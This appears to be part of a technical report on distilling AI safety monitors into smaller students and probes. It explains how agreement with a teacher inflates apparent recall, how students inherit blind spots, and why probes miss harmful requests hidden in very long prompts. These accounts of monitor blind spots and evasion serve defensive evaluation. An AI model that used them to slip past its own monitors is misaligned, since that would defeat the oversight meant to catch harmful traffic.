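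$$\text{apparent recall}=\frac{\pi\,r_S\,r_T+(1-\pi)\,f_S\,f_T}{\pi\,r_T+(1-\pi)\,f_T}.$$

Apparent recall is the share of exchanges that both models flag divided by the share that the teacher flags. In the million exchanges, independence would mean that the original student and the teacher both flagged about 441 harmful exchanges and almost no harmless ones. Dividing 441 by the teacher's 1,200 flags gives an apparent recall of about 37%, far below the true 63%, because 500 of those flags are false alarms. An independent student would correctly pass nearly all of the false alarms, and the comparison would count each pass as a miss. Subtil and colleagues show that under independence an imperfect reference can lower the apparent recall of a useful test but never raise it.

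The apparent recall in the example is 90%, so correlation accounts for the other 53 percentage points. Subtil and colleagues express its effect as an extra term,

$$\frac{\pi\,\xi+(1-\pi)\,\varepsilon}{\pi\,r_T+(1-\pi)\,f_T},$$

where $\xi$ is the covariance of the two verdicts among harmful exchanges and $\varepsilon$ is their covariance among harmless ones. In counts, the models jointly flag 189 more harmful exchanges than independent models would, and about 450 more harmless ones. Most of the inflation therefore comes from false alarms that the student has copied.

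Obradović (2023) reviews this literature in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*. According to the review, Valenstein concluded that a new test's apparent sensitivity and specificity are higher than the true values when its errors are highly correlated with those of the reference test, and that a slight correlation can push them either way. Obradović objects that Valenstein never defined "highly correlated". In the numerical example behind the claim, the new test repeats all of the reference test's errors.

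A more moderate correlation can have the opposite effect. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test accuracy*, considered two tests with moderately correlated errors, each with 80% sensitivity and specificity. Apparent sensitivity was too low when the disease was rare and too high when it was common.

That seems to count against worrying about monitors, since harmful traffic is rare. To see why it doesn't settle the matter, split the two kinds of recall into parts. Let $p$ be the teacher's precision, $h$ the share of the teacher's correct flags that the student repeats, $g$ the share of its false alarms that the student repeats, and $m$ the share of its misses that the student catches. Then

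$$\text{apparent recall}=p\,h+(1-p)\,g,\qquad \text{true recall}=r_T\,h+(1-r_T)\,m.$$

Apparent recall doesn't include $m$, the student's performance on the cases where the teacher fails. When harm is rare, most of the teacher's flags may be false alarms, so apparent recall mainly measures $g$. If the student in the example had repeated none of the 500 false alarms, its apparent recall would have been $630/1{,}200$, or 52.5%, below its true recall. Because it repeated 90% of them, its apparent recall was 90%. High recall against the teacher on live traffic may therefore show little more than that the student copies the teacher's false alarms.

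### Bounds without assuming independence

Nobody can observe the correlation without knowing the truth, so Obradović makes no assumption about it. Instead of a single estimate, partial identification reports every value of the true recall consistent with the data. The method still requires the reference test's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose a developer knows that, among the million exchanges, the teacher catches 700 of the 1,000 harmful ones and raises 500 false alarms. The developer also knows that both models flag 1,080 exchanges and that the student alone flags another 100. In the worst case, the 1,080 include all 500 of the teacher's false alarms and the student's 100 extra flags are also false alarms, so the student catches 580 harmful exchanges. In the best case, the 1,080 include all 700 of the teacher's correct flags and the 100 extra flags are also correct, so the student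 catches 800. The student's true recall is therefore between 58% and 80%. Obradović proves that bounds of this kind are as narrow as possible without further assumptions.

In the worst case, the student repeats every one of the teacher's false alarms and catches nothing the teacher missed. The student in the example comes close to that, so its actual recall of 63% is near the bottom of the range, while its apparent recall of 90% is above the range.

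A developer who is willing to assume some correlation between the student's errors and the teacher's can narrow the range. Obradović formalises one such assumption, the "tendency to wrongly agree": when the reference makes a mistake, the new test is at least as likely to repeat it as to avoid it. The assumption can only lower the top of the range. It makes no difference for the original student, because that student has too few flags of its own to have caught more than half of the teacher's misses. For the improved student, it cuts the maximum recall from 90% to 85%.

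Uncertainty about the teacher matters much more. Suppose the developer knows about the teacher's 700 correct flags and 500 false alarms, but knows only that it missed between 100 and 1,000 harmful exchanges. The original student's recall could then be anywhere from 34% to 100%. Even many more comparisons between the two models would not narrow that range much, because they don't show how many harmful exchanges the teacher missed.

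Obradović applied the method to BinaxNOW, a widely used rapid test for COVID-19. In the final results of the study behind its emergency authorisation, the test detected 84.6% of the people who had tested positive on a laboratory PCR test. But PCR misses some infections too. If PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, and the rapid test detects none of the infections that PCR misses, the rapid test's true sensitivity is $0.9\times 0.846$, or 76.1%. In the most favourable case consistent with the data, it is 80%. The FDA initially required an estimated sensitivity of at least 80%. The test comfortably met that requirement when measured against PCR, but its true sensitivity may have been below 80%.

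### Why a student's errors follow its teacher's

A rapid test and a PCR test tend to miss the same infections because neither can detect a virus that the swab didn't pick up. Subtil and colleagues mention another common cause, which is that many tests detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Something similar should hold for any two safety monitors, since a blunt request for malware is easy for both to recognise and a well-disguised one is hard for both.

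A distilled student usually learns the policy only from the teacher's labels, so if the teacher passes a whole category of harmful requests, the training data consistently presents that category as harmless.

Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the intuition that classifiers are more likely to be correct when they agree. They combine it with logical constraints, such as that an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories. On four real-world data sets, they estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points without using labels. This is a fair argument for treating agreement as evidence of accuracy when classifiers reach their verdicts in different ways. It is much weaker when one classifier learned its verdicts from the other, and even separately built models may share more errors than one would hope.

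Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, explain that for a second model's disagreements to reveal a classifier's mistakes, it has to agree with the classifier where the classifier is right and disagree where it is wrong. They observe that the two models usually agree on the correct cases because they learn from the same training data. Disagreement on the mistakes is harder to get, and a second model that makes similar mistakes leads to an overestimate of accuracy. They therefore train groups of models to disagree with the classifier on suspected mistakes. Distillation, by contrast, trains the student to agree with the teacher everywhere, including on the teacher's mistakes.

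Even so, a student won't necessarily repeat a particular mistake its teacher makes. Some of their errors should differ, because a student has its own limits and a probe uses activations while its teacher uses text. The Iris probe flagged some harmful-looking chunks that its judge had passed, and these are probably mistakes by the judge that the probe didn't repeat.

### Does closer copying make a better student?

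Researchers who study distillation in general call agreement with the teacher *fidelity*, and several groups have measured whether it correlates with accuracy. Stanton and colleagues point out that fidelity is easy to misread. If three independently trained models have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, the 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%. The 75% model would look like a better copy of the 95% model than the 55% model would, even though neither was trained to copy it.

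Researchers studying distillation trained a control student by the same procedure as the real student but from an independent teacher, then measured how often it agreed with the original teacher. If the control agrees about as often as the real student does, most of the agreement comes from both students being good at the task. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the best students of a five-network teacher matched it on only about 86% of test images, and the control students often agreed with it nearly as much.

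The same control would be useful for safety monitors. On live traffic, almost any reasonable classifier will match the teacher on nearly every exchange, because nearly every exchange is harmless. If a student of a different teacher matched the original teacher's *flags* almost as often as the real student did, the developer would have some evidence that the flags reflect the policy rather than the peculiarities of one teacher. The evidence would be weak if the two teachers were similar models.

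Stanton and colleagues also found that copying the teacher more closely doesn't always make the student more accurate. When the student and teacher had the same architecture, adding synthetic images to the training set raised fidelity but lowered the student's accuracy, because the student was already more accurate than its teacher. When the teacher was a group of three networks, accuracy rose slightly with fidelity.

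Later studies disagree about the general pattern. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of training data and compared each distilled student with a matching student trained on the true labels. Distillation raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points with a tenth of the CIFAR-100 data and by about 2 with all of it. Across data sets and training-set sizes, the gain from distillation had a strong positive correlation with fidelity. No student matched its teacher perfectly, but they conclude that most of the gain goes along with closer agreement. They present this as a revision of Stanton and colleagues' conclusion.

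Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found no significant positive correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation was negative on all six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from −0.09 to −0.63, though only two of the six results were statistically significant. On eight tests of common sense, it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none of the results was significant. These correlations pool students of different sizes, and the larger students tended to agree less with their teachers, so the results don't show how a given student's performance would change if it copied its teacher more closely.

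The error identity can reconcile much of this. Further training that removes disagreements between student and teacher lowers the student's error rate if the student was wrong in more than half of them, and raises it if the teacher was. Most of the students that Lanzillotta and colleagues trained had far less data than their teachers, so the teacher was usually right when the two disagreed. An identical network trained on the same images is about as good as its teacher, so copying the teacher more closely can remove as many disagreements where the student was right as where it was wrong.

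By that reasoning, rising agreement is decent evidence of progress while a monitor is still much worse than its teacher, and weaker evidence as the monitor catches up. But accuracy in all these experiments was averaged over common categories. A student monitor could be much weaker than its teacher overall and still be right in most of the few disagreements that involve a harmful case the teacher missed.

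### What agreement does establish

Comparing the student with the teacher finds errors that the student makes and the teacher doesn't. In the million exchanges, the teacher flagged 120 that the original student passed, and 70 of those were harmful. The comparison finds all 70, but not the other 300 harmful exchanges that the student missed, because the teacher missed them too. It will also expose faults that affect only the student, such as a badly chosen threshold or a probe that no longer fits after an update to the guarded model.

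Agreement can also give a real guarantee if the developer has already measured the teacher's recall against ground truth. Let $q$ be the share of all exchanges that the teacher flags and the student passes. Even if every one of them is harmful, the student's recall is at least

$$r_S\ge r_T-\frac{q}{\pi}.$$

For the original student, this is $0.70-0.12=0.58$, the bottom of the range found earlier. The guarantee becomes useful when the teacher is better and the student copies it more closely. If the teacher had a true recall of 95% and the student let through only 12 exchanges per million that the teacher flagged, the student's recall would be at least 93.8%. A developer could validate one teacher carefully and then use agreement to approve a series of students, without labeling exchanges specifically for each one.

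Dividing by the base rate $\pi$ makes this a demanding test when harm is rare. If one exchange in a thousand is harmful, a student could agree with a perfect teacher on 99.9% of exchanges and still miss every harmful one.

The guarantee also requires the teacher's recall to have been measured on the same kind of traffic that the student will screen. In rare circumstances, the FDA similarly accepts estimates of a medical test's sensitivity and specificity from a study without a reference standard. It does so, for example, when earlier evaluations in similar populations have established the comparison test's accuracy against such a standard.

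The traffic reaching a safety monitor can change quickly, because attackers look for requests that get through. If they found a new disguise that neither model detects and sent another 1,000 harmful exchanges in that form, the original student's true recall would fall from 63% to 31.5%, while its agreement with the teacher would remain at 99.978%. To keep relying on agreement, the developer would have to measure the teacher's recall again on traffic that includes the new attacks.

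## Does the student keep its teacher's mistakes?

Whether a student repeats its teacher's mistakes depends mainly on how consistently the teacher makes them. Scattered mistakes tend to cancel out during training. But if the teacher makes the same mistake every time, nothing in the labels distinguishes the mistake from the intended policy.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 harmful requests, 100 of each of ten kinds. Two teachers each label all of them and get 10% wrong. The first makes its mistakes at random, so about ten requests of each kind are mislabeled. The second labels nine kinds perfectly but labels every request of the tenth kind safe (say, orders to destroy data that are phrased as routine maintenance).

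A simple student could judge a new request by majority vote among the most similar training examples. With the first teacher's labels and five neighbours, the vote is wrong only if at least three of the five labels are wrong, and the probability of that is 0.86%. With eleven neighbours, the probability of a wrong vote falls to 0.03%, so the student is far more accurate than its teacher. With the second teacher's labels, the vote is wrong on every request of the tenth kind, and collecting more labels from the same teacher wouldn't change that.

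The usual training loss has an effect similar to taking a vote. For a group of requests that the student can't tell apart, the loss is lowest when the student's score equals the average label. The first teacher's labels average 0.9 for harmful requests, and 0.1 for harmless ones if it errs equally often on those, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies both kinds correctly. In the second teacher's blind spot, the labels average 0, so the student learns to classify these requests as harmless with high confidence.

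Many real mistakes fall in between. If a teacher catches 30% of one kind of harm, the student's score for it settles near 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 would pass all of it and a threshold of 0.2 would flag all of it. Averaging removes correct labels as readily as wrong ones when they are in the minority.

Whether the student keeps a mistake also depends on which requests it can tell apart. Suppose the teacher often misses harmful requests written in slang. A student that can detect slang may learn to treat it as a sign that a request is harmless. If the student's inputs don't show slang, it will treat those requests like others of the same kind, and the teacher's mistakes will average out.

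### What language models get wrong

Language models' labelling mistakes follow patterns. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared these mistakes with artificial noise on SemEval, a data set that asks which of nine relationships a sentence describes. Meta's open model Llama-3-70b got about half of the labels wrong. Its accuracy varied widely between relationships, and its wrong answers reflected real similarities between categories. The three language models they compared also made similar mistakes.

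They then trained BERT, a small language model, on several sets of labels, each about half wrong, and tested it against the correct labels.

| Source of the wrong labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the student |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips to any other category | 50.0% | 65.1% |
| Flips that depend on features of each example | 50.0% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-70b | 47.5% | 51.6% |
| Flips from each category to one other category | 50.0% | 41.0% |

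The student gained 15 percentage points over randomly corrupted labels but only 4 over Llama's. Across ten combinations of language model and prompt on this task, the student beat its teacher by an average of 3.6 points, ranging from 0.4 points worse to 7.6 points better. On three other tasks, where Llama-3-70b was right between 74% and 96% of the time, the student ranged from 6.3 points worse than its teacher to 0.6 points better. So some of a language model's mistakes average out, but the student seems to keep most of them.

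Ye and colleagues recovered part of the loss without using any correct labels. Their method suggests better labels for suspicious examples based on the labels of similar texts, and it raised the score of the student trained on Llama's labels from 51.6% to 64.3%. The method works only where most of the neighbouring labels are right, so it is unlikely to correct mistakes the teacher makes consistently on similar texts.

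A safety judge's mistakes can fall mostly in one direction. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to decide whether chatbots' answers were harmful. To test the judge, they took 100 answers it had called safe and 100 it had called unsafe, and two of them labelled all 200 without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with the human labels on 93% of the answers, more than any of the three other models they tried. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had called the answer safe and the people considered it harmful.

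The 93% agreement rate may overstate how well the judge would work in use. In the sample, 13% of the answers it passed were harmful, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 21%. If the same rates held in a setting where the judge flagged only one answer in ten, then out of 1,000 answers it would correctly flag about 99 harmful ones and pass another 117, giving a recall of about 46%.

A student trained on this judge might average away the misses if they were scattered thinly among harmful answers of every kind, but it would learn them if they were concentrated in a few kinds. Kumar and colleagues don't break the 13 misses down by kind of harm, so we can't tell from their check which is true. They had also used the judge to select training data for their chatbots, so some harmful answers it passed could have been included as examples of safe behaviour.

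### Adding wrong labels on purpose

A more controlled way to study whether a student inherits its teacher's mistakes is to corrupt a known share of the labels and retrain the student. Khan and Misri did this in November 2026 in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, using Laya, a classifier with about 395 million parameters. Laya reads a message and picks one of several listed answers, such as which department should handle a support ticket. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote and labelled all 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test examples.

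Khan and Misri corrupted the training labels in two ways. Symmetric noise replaces a label with another answer chosen at random. Confusable-pair noise always replaces it with the wrong answer that Laya is most likely to confuse with the right one. For example, it relabels login problems as password problems.

| Labels corrupted | Type of noise | Test accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.9% | |
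| 10% | Symmetric | 86.7% | −0.2 points |
| 20% | Symmetric | 83.5% | −3.4 points |
| 40% | Symmetric | 78.1% | −8.7 points |
| 20% | Confusable-pair | 79.4% | −7.4 points |

Each noisy result comes from a single training run. The change at 10% noise has a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4 points, so a small drop is possible. Still, confusable-pair noise did more than twice as much damage as symmetric noise at the same rate. Training on the full set with 20% confusable-pair noise worked roughly as well as training on 455 clean examples, compared with about 1,100 for symmetric noise.

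The difference comes from how the wrong labels are spread across the other answers. When a question has twelve possible answers and 40% of labels are wrong at random, the right answer still has 60% of the labels and each wrong one has under 4%. If all the wrong labels go to one answer, that answer has 40%. Khan and Misri didn't train Laya with that much confusable-pair noise, but a simple classifier they trained on word and letter sequences lost 35.1 points with it, compared with 19.5 under symmetric noise.

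Averaging also needs enough data. With half the training examples, 20% symmetric noise cost Laya 5.6 points instead of 3.4.

These results don't carry over directly to a safety monitor. A monitor that answers yes or no can give only one wrong answer, so the two types of noise are the same. Khan and Misri also chose which examples to corrupt at random within each category, so neither type tests what matters for a monitor, which is whether the wrong labels are concentrated on particular kinds of request. A student that completely learned a blind spot covering 20% of cases would lose the full 20 points of accuracy.

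Noise did affect Laya's confidence. The clean versions were overconfident by about 6.6 points, while the version with 20% symmetric noise was underconfident by 12.3. Part of this shift came from tuning the confidence on data that also contained wrong labels, but we would expect such a shift if the student's scores approach the average label. A blind spot would not lower confidence in this way, because the labels there all agree with one another.

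Khan and Misri acknowledge that every label in the study is "a model opinion", so accuracy means agreement with the labeller. They had Qwen screen the examples in a second, blind pass, but that could not remove mistakes Qwen made both times. The experiment measures the harm from mistakes the researchers added, but it does not measure the harm from mistakes already in the labels.

To get some idea of those, they had a model from another family label the test set. Its labels differed from Qwen's on 37 of the 1,065 examples, or 3.5%. Of the 33 differences on multiple-choice questions, 16 involved the confusable answer. That is about 48%, compared with the 27% expected from choosing at random among the wrong answers. The sample is small, but the result is in the same direction as Ye and colleagues' results.

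### Using the teacher to estimate errors

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, study a teacher trained on labelled data and a student that has to work on new, unlabelled inputs. They prove that in one mathematical setting, ordinary distillation from a biased teacher on the new inputs leaves the student with an error that never falls below a fixed level, however much data the teacher is trained on and however well the student is tuned.

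Their alternative is to fit the teacher to the student's errors. The student first makes predictions on the labelled data, where its errors are known. The teacher then learns to predict those errors and estimates the student's errors on the new inputs. The student adjusts its predictions using these estimates, and the process repeats.

A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose the teacher always captures 80% of whatever pattern it has to learn. A student that copies it captures only 80% of the true pattern. With the new method, the teacher next learns the missing 20% and captures 80% of that, which brings the student to 96%. Another round brings it to 99.2%.

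In the setting of the proof, the student's squared error falls at the fastest rate any method could achieve. In one typical case, eight times as much labelled data cuts that error to a quarter. But the result holds only for a specially constructed family of problems, and both models use kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth functions and deliberately shrinks them.

Yamamoto and Wainwright also tried the method on photographs in ten categories, with teachers they had deliberately made too simple. When they distorted the new photographs only mildly, ordinary matching did slightly better. As the distortion grew, their method overtook ordinary matching, most clearly with the more limited teacher.

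To use this method, a developer of safety monitors would need true labels, because the teacher has to learn the student's errors. If the teacher supplied the labels, those "errors" would only be disagreements with the teacher. The teacher must also capture at least part of every pattern. In the simplified example, a teacher that captured 0% of a pattern would estimate the student's error on it as zero, and the student would never improve there. The method is therefore better suited to a teacher that underestimates a kind of harm than to one that can't recognise it.

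### How a student can beat its teacher

There is good evidence that a student can outperform the model that labelled its data, so it doesn't have to inherit all of its teacher's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model of the GPT-2 type. GPT-4 did better than its teacher on a variety of tasks, though not as well as when it trained on correct labels. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used the weak model to stand in for the people.

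Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a theory of when this happens. Let $D(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between the outputs of $f$ and $g$. If $S$ is the student, $T$ the teacher and $f^*$ the truth, their main theorem is

$$D(S,f^*)\le D(T,f^*)-D(S,T).$$

The last term, $D(S,T)$, is the *misfit*, which measures how far the student remains from its teacher after training. The student improves on the teacher by at least the misfit. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has no misfit and does not improve on it.

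The two teachers from the start of this section illustrate the theorem. Suppose the student can give only one score to each kind of request. The first teacher gets 10% of the harmful requests wrong at random, so its squared error on them is 0.10. The student learns to score them 0.9. Its misfit is $0.9\times0.1^2+0.1\times0.9^2=0.09$, and its squared error against the truth is $0.1^2=0.01$. That error is 0.09 lower than the teacher's, which is exactly the misfit. With the second teacher, the student can match every label, including the wrong ones, so its misfit is zero and its error is the same as the teacher's.

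The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The student finds the best possible fit to the teacher under squared error.
- The functions it chooses from form a convex set, which means that a weighted average of any two of them is also available.
- The truth is one of those functions.

The proof is geometric. The student is the point in the set closest to the teacher, and the truth is another point in the set. Because the set is convex, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the inequality.

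These assumptions are strong, as the previous section's error identity, $e_S=e_T+d-2a$, illustrates. For yes-or-no verdicts, the student's error rate could be lower than the teacher's by the full disagreement rate $d$ only if $a=d$, meaning that the teacher was wrong in every disagreement. The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no verdicts, because yes-or-no functions don't form a convex set.

Charikar and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data, predicting properties of molecules, and scoring essays and reviews. The gain generally followed the misfit closely. They also relaxed the last assumption, which adds error terms that can be large. On one set of molecules, subtracting the misfit from the teacher's error gave −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, while the student's actual error was 1.39.

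The theory extends to classification, but only under restrictive conditions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a similar inequality for cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. But the student has to minimise a reversed version of the usual distance between its probabilities and the teacher's. It also needs soft labels, because the reversed distance becomes infinite when the teacher gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The theory also has a convexity condition that a single logistic regression doesn't meet, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju average many of them, for example 100. An ordinary distilled monitor meets few of these conditions, so the theory suggests what is possible but doesn't guarantee it.

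### Does this apply to a probe?

A probe can count as the strong student in Charikar and colleagues' theory, even though it is tiny compared with its teacher. In that theory, strength depends on the quality of the representation a model starts from, and the strong student is, like a probe, a simple function fitted to a powerful network's activations.

So a probe could outperform its teacher if the activations contain the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and if the teacher's mistakes are hard to reproduce from those activations. The second condition is more doubtful. If the teacher passes every destructive request phrased as maintenance, a strong model's activations very likely encode that phrasing, and the probe can learn to pass those requests too.

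Charikar and colleagues also reversed the roles, giving the teacher the better representation. The misfit then matched the student's *loss* of accuracy. Whether disagreement means the student improved or got worse therefore depends on which model started with the better representation. The larger model doesn't always have the better one. When the researchers cut the data for learning representations, a two-layer network learned a better representation than an eight-layer network did.

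A small language model distilled from a much larger one is probably in the reverse position, at least when both read the same text. It is less clear which position a probe is in. The Iris probe seems to have caught some cases that its judge missed, so some of its disagreement with the judge was probably an improvement.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe did about as well when trained on hard labels from the data pipeline as on a larger classifier's soft labels. This is a little more evidence that the larger classifier's mistakes weren't the main limit on the probe's performance, since changing the source of the labels should then have made a noticeable difference. But the two sources may share mistakes, particularly if the larger classifier learned from the same pipeline, and probes with similar overall performance could still fail on different inputs.

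OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its model that reasons from a written policy. The classifiers' advantage depended on the quality of those labels, so the finding doesn't show that a classifier can beat the model that labelled its training data. A developer who replaced the labels with gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts might lose that advantage.

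### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Students can also pick up traits that have no visible connection to their training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, and their mathematical explanation also requires the two to start from the same or very similar weights. No published study appears to have shown this effect in a safety monitor. A probe seems unlikely to pick up traits this way, because it doesn't start from its teacher's weights and yes-or-no verdicts carry little information. A monitor fine-tuned from the same base model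 as its teacher is more likely to, especially if it trains on the teacher's probabilities or on text that the teacher wrote. The effect can also occur in classifiers. In another experiment from the paper, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits from its teacher's outputs on images of pure noise.

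## Does distillation enlarge mistakes or add new ones?

A student can make errors that its teacher does not. It may turn a partial weakness into a serious one, for example by catching 30% of some kind of harm when the teacher catches 60%. It may also fail on cases that the teacher handles easily, because a small model or a probe captures less detail from its input. Comparing the student with the teacher can reveal these errors, but only if the test includes cases where they occur.

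### Weaknesses that grow in the student

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, looked for the first effect by studying shortcuts, which are features that usually accompany the right answer but don't determine it. One of their data sets shows birds against backgrounds of land or water. A model that relies only on the background can often tell a water bird from a land bird, but it will misjudge a water bird on land. In another task, the model must judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and the misleading feature is how many words they share.

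The researchers trained four families of models, each in five sizes, both normally and with methods designed to discourage shortcuts. They then distilled the larger models into the smaller ones and tested teachers and students on familiar data, which resembles the training set, and on shifted data, where shortcuts tend to give the wrong answer.

On average, the students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on familiar data and 7.3 points below on shifted data. They generally agreed with their teachers on familiar data but often disagreed on shifted data. Only the smallest students agreed with their teachers more on shifted data than on familiar data.

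These students were small as well as distilled, so the team also trained models of the same size without a teacher. The distilled models did somewhat better on familiar data and about the same on shifted data. Small size therefore seems to have caused most of the loss on shifted data, and distillation seems not to have prevented it. A larger teacher did not reliably help either. Better training data helped most, cutting the gap to 2.3 points on familiar data and 5.4 on shifted data.

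A student can also do badly on rare kinds of harm because training minimises the average loss, and a category with few examples contributes little to it. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, ran into this problem when they distilled Llama Guard 3. The teacher sorted about 97,000 prompts into seven categories of harm or none. Only about 1,300 fell under self-harm, so a student that never flagged self-harm could still have agreed with its teacher on more than 98% of the training set.

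The team therefore multiplied the penalty for missing a rare category by the square root of the ratio of prompts outside the category to prompts inside it, up to a limit of 12. For self-harm, the multiplier is about eight. When they removed this correction from one of the students that use the least compute, its F1 score for self-harm (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) fell from 0.573 to 0.196, and its recall across all harmful prompts fell from 48.7% to 26.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but drops this large are unlikely to be noise.

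The team scored the final models against labels from public benchmarks instead of the teacher's labels. The table gives F1 scores for five of the seven categories.

| Category | Teacher, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 student, 500 million | DistilBERT student, 66 million | MiniLM student, 22 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 | 0.668 |
| Self-harm | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
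| Harmful advice | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Sensitive information | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 | 0.424 |
| Illicit acts | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 | 0.296 |

Distillation seems to have enlarged the teacher's mistakes on harmful advice. The teacher was already weak in this category, and the DistilBERT and MiniLM students both scored more than a quarter lower than the teacher, compared with 9% and 14% lower on physical harm. But the teacher was just as weak on sensitive information, where MiniLM scored slightly higher than the teacher. The harmful-advice scores are also based on only 76 prompts.

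Overall recall did not reveal a problem. DistilBERT flagged 77.1% of all harmful prompts, compared with 73.6% for its teacher, although it also raised about twice as many false alarms on harmless prompts.

An average can also hide a loss on a whole data set. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) distilled the same teacher into a model with 435 million parameters. The student's average F1 score over four benchmarks was 0.727, above the teacher's 0.708, but on a benchmark from OpenAI it scored 0.709 against the teacher's 0.806. They blamed the limited variety of harmful prompts in the training set, so they had a language model write 100,000 more and the teacher label them. This raised the student's score on a measure of how well it ranked the OpenAI cases from 0.787 to 0.879, close to the teacher's 0.887. Its F1 score there rose only to 0.724, which suggests that much of the remaining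 gap came from a badly placed threshold.

Research outside AI safety has had mixed results for rare groups. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) review earlier studies which found that two other ways to shrink a model, pruning (deleting some of its weights) and quantization (storing them less precisely), could hurt under-represented groups most. In their own experiments on distilled image classifiers, as many as 41% of categories showed a statistically significant change in relative accuracy, which could be for better or worse. Some of those changes are surely due to chance, because their significance threshold would flag about 5% of categories even if distillation had no effect.

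*Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared pruning with distillation in speech recognition. Pruning half the weights of Whisper-large-v3 raised the word error rate by 7.9 percentage points for Black speakers and by 0.4 for Asian speakers. Distillation made the transcripts worse for every group, but it lowered the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates in 21 of 27 settings.

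The ratio between two groups' error rates can fall even as the difference between them grows. If the rates rose from 10% and 20% to 13% and 24%, the ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.85, but the difference would grow from 10 to 11 percentage points. The difference matters more for a monitor because every extra miss lets a harmful exchange through.

A monitor's traffic can be divided by language. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that a monitor with 9 billion parameters lost 3.8 points of recall in languages with plenty of training text and 5.5 points in those with little. Two monitors with 4 billion parameters shifted towards blocking too much in Swahili and Amharic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B were stable in every language group. If a stable model taught an unstable one, they would disagree more in Swahili, but this would barely change an overall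 agreement rate measured mostly on English.

### What a cheap reader can miss

The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini failed badly on inputs that a large language model handled well. The team trained most of them on short prompts only, then tested them on harmful requests hidden in very long ones. A test prompt might contain several whole code repositories, with the request placed before, after or between them. The table shows the share of these attacks each monitor missed and the share of harmless long prompts it flagged.

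| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, scored by its highest tokens | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
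| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The linear probe failed because it averages its scores over every token in the prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that score +10 each, and the other 900,000 tokens score −1 each. The average is about −0.998, barely above the −1 it would be without the request.

An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, which works on short prompts. If each token of the request gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request carries about 94% of the total weight in a 2,000-token prompt, but the same request carries about 3% in a 900,000-token prompt.

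One possible fix is to use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. This caught every long attack, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, because a longer prompt has more tokens that could score high by accident. For example, if one harmless token in ten million scored high, independently of the others, the probe would wrongly flag 0.01% of 1,000-token prompts and 8.6% of 900,000-token prompts.

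The team chose a compromise design that takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, found another design that worked about as well. Both designs learned only from short prompts. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also fixed the problem, but at 22 times the training cost.

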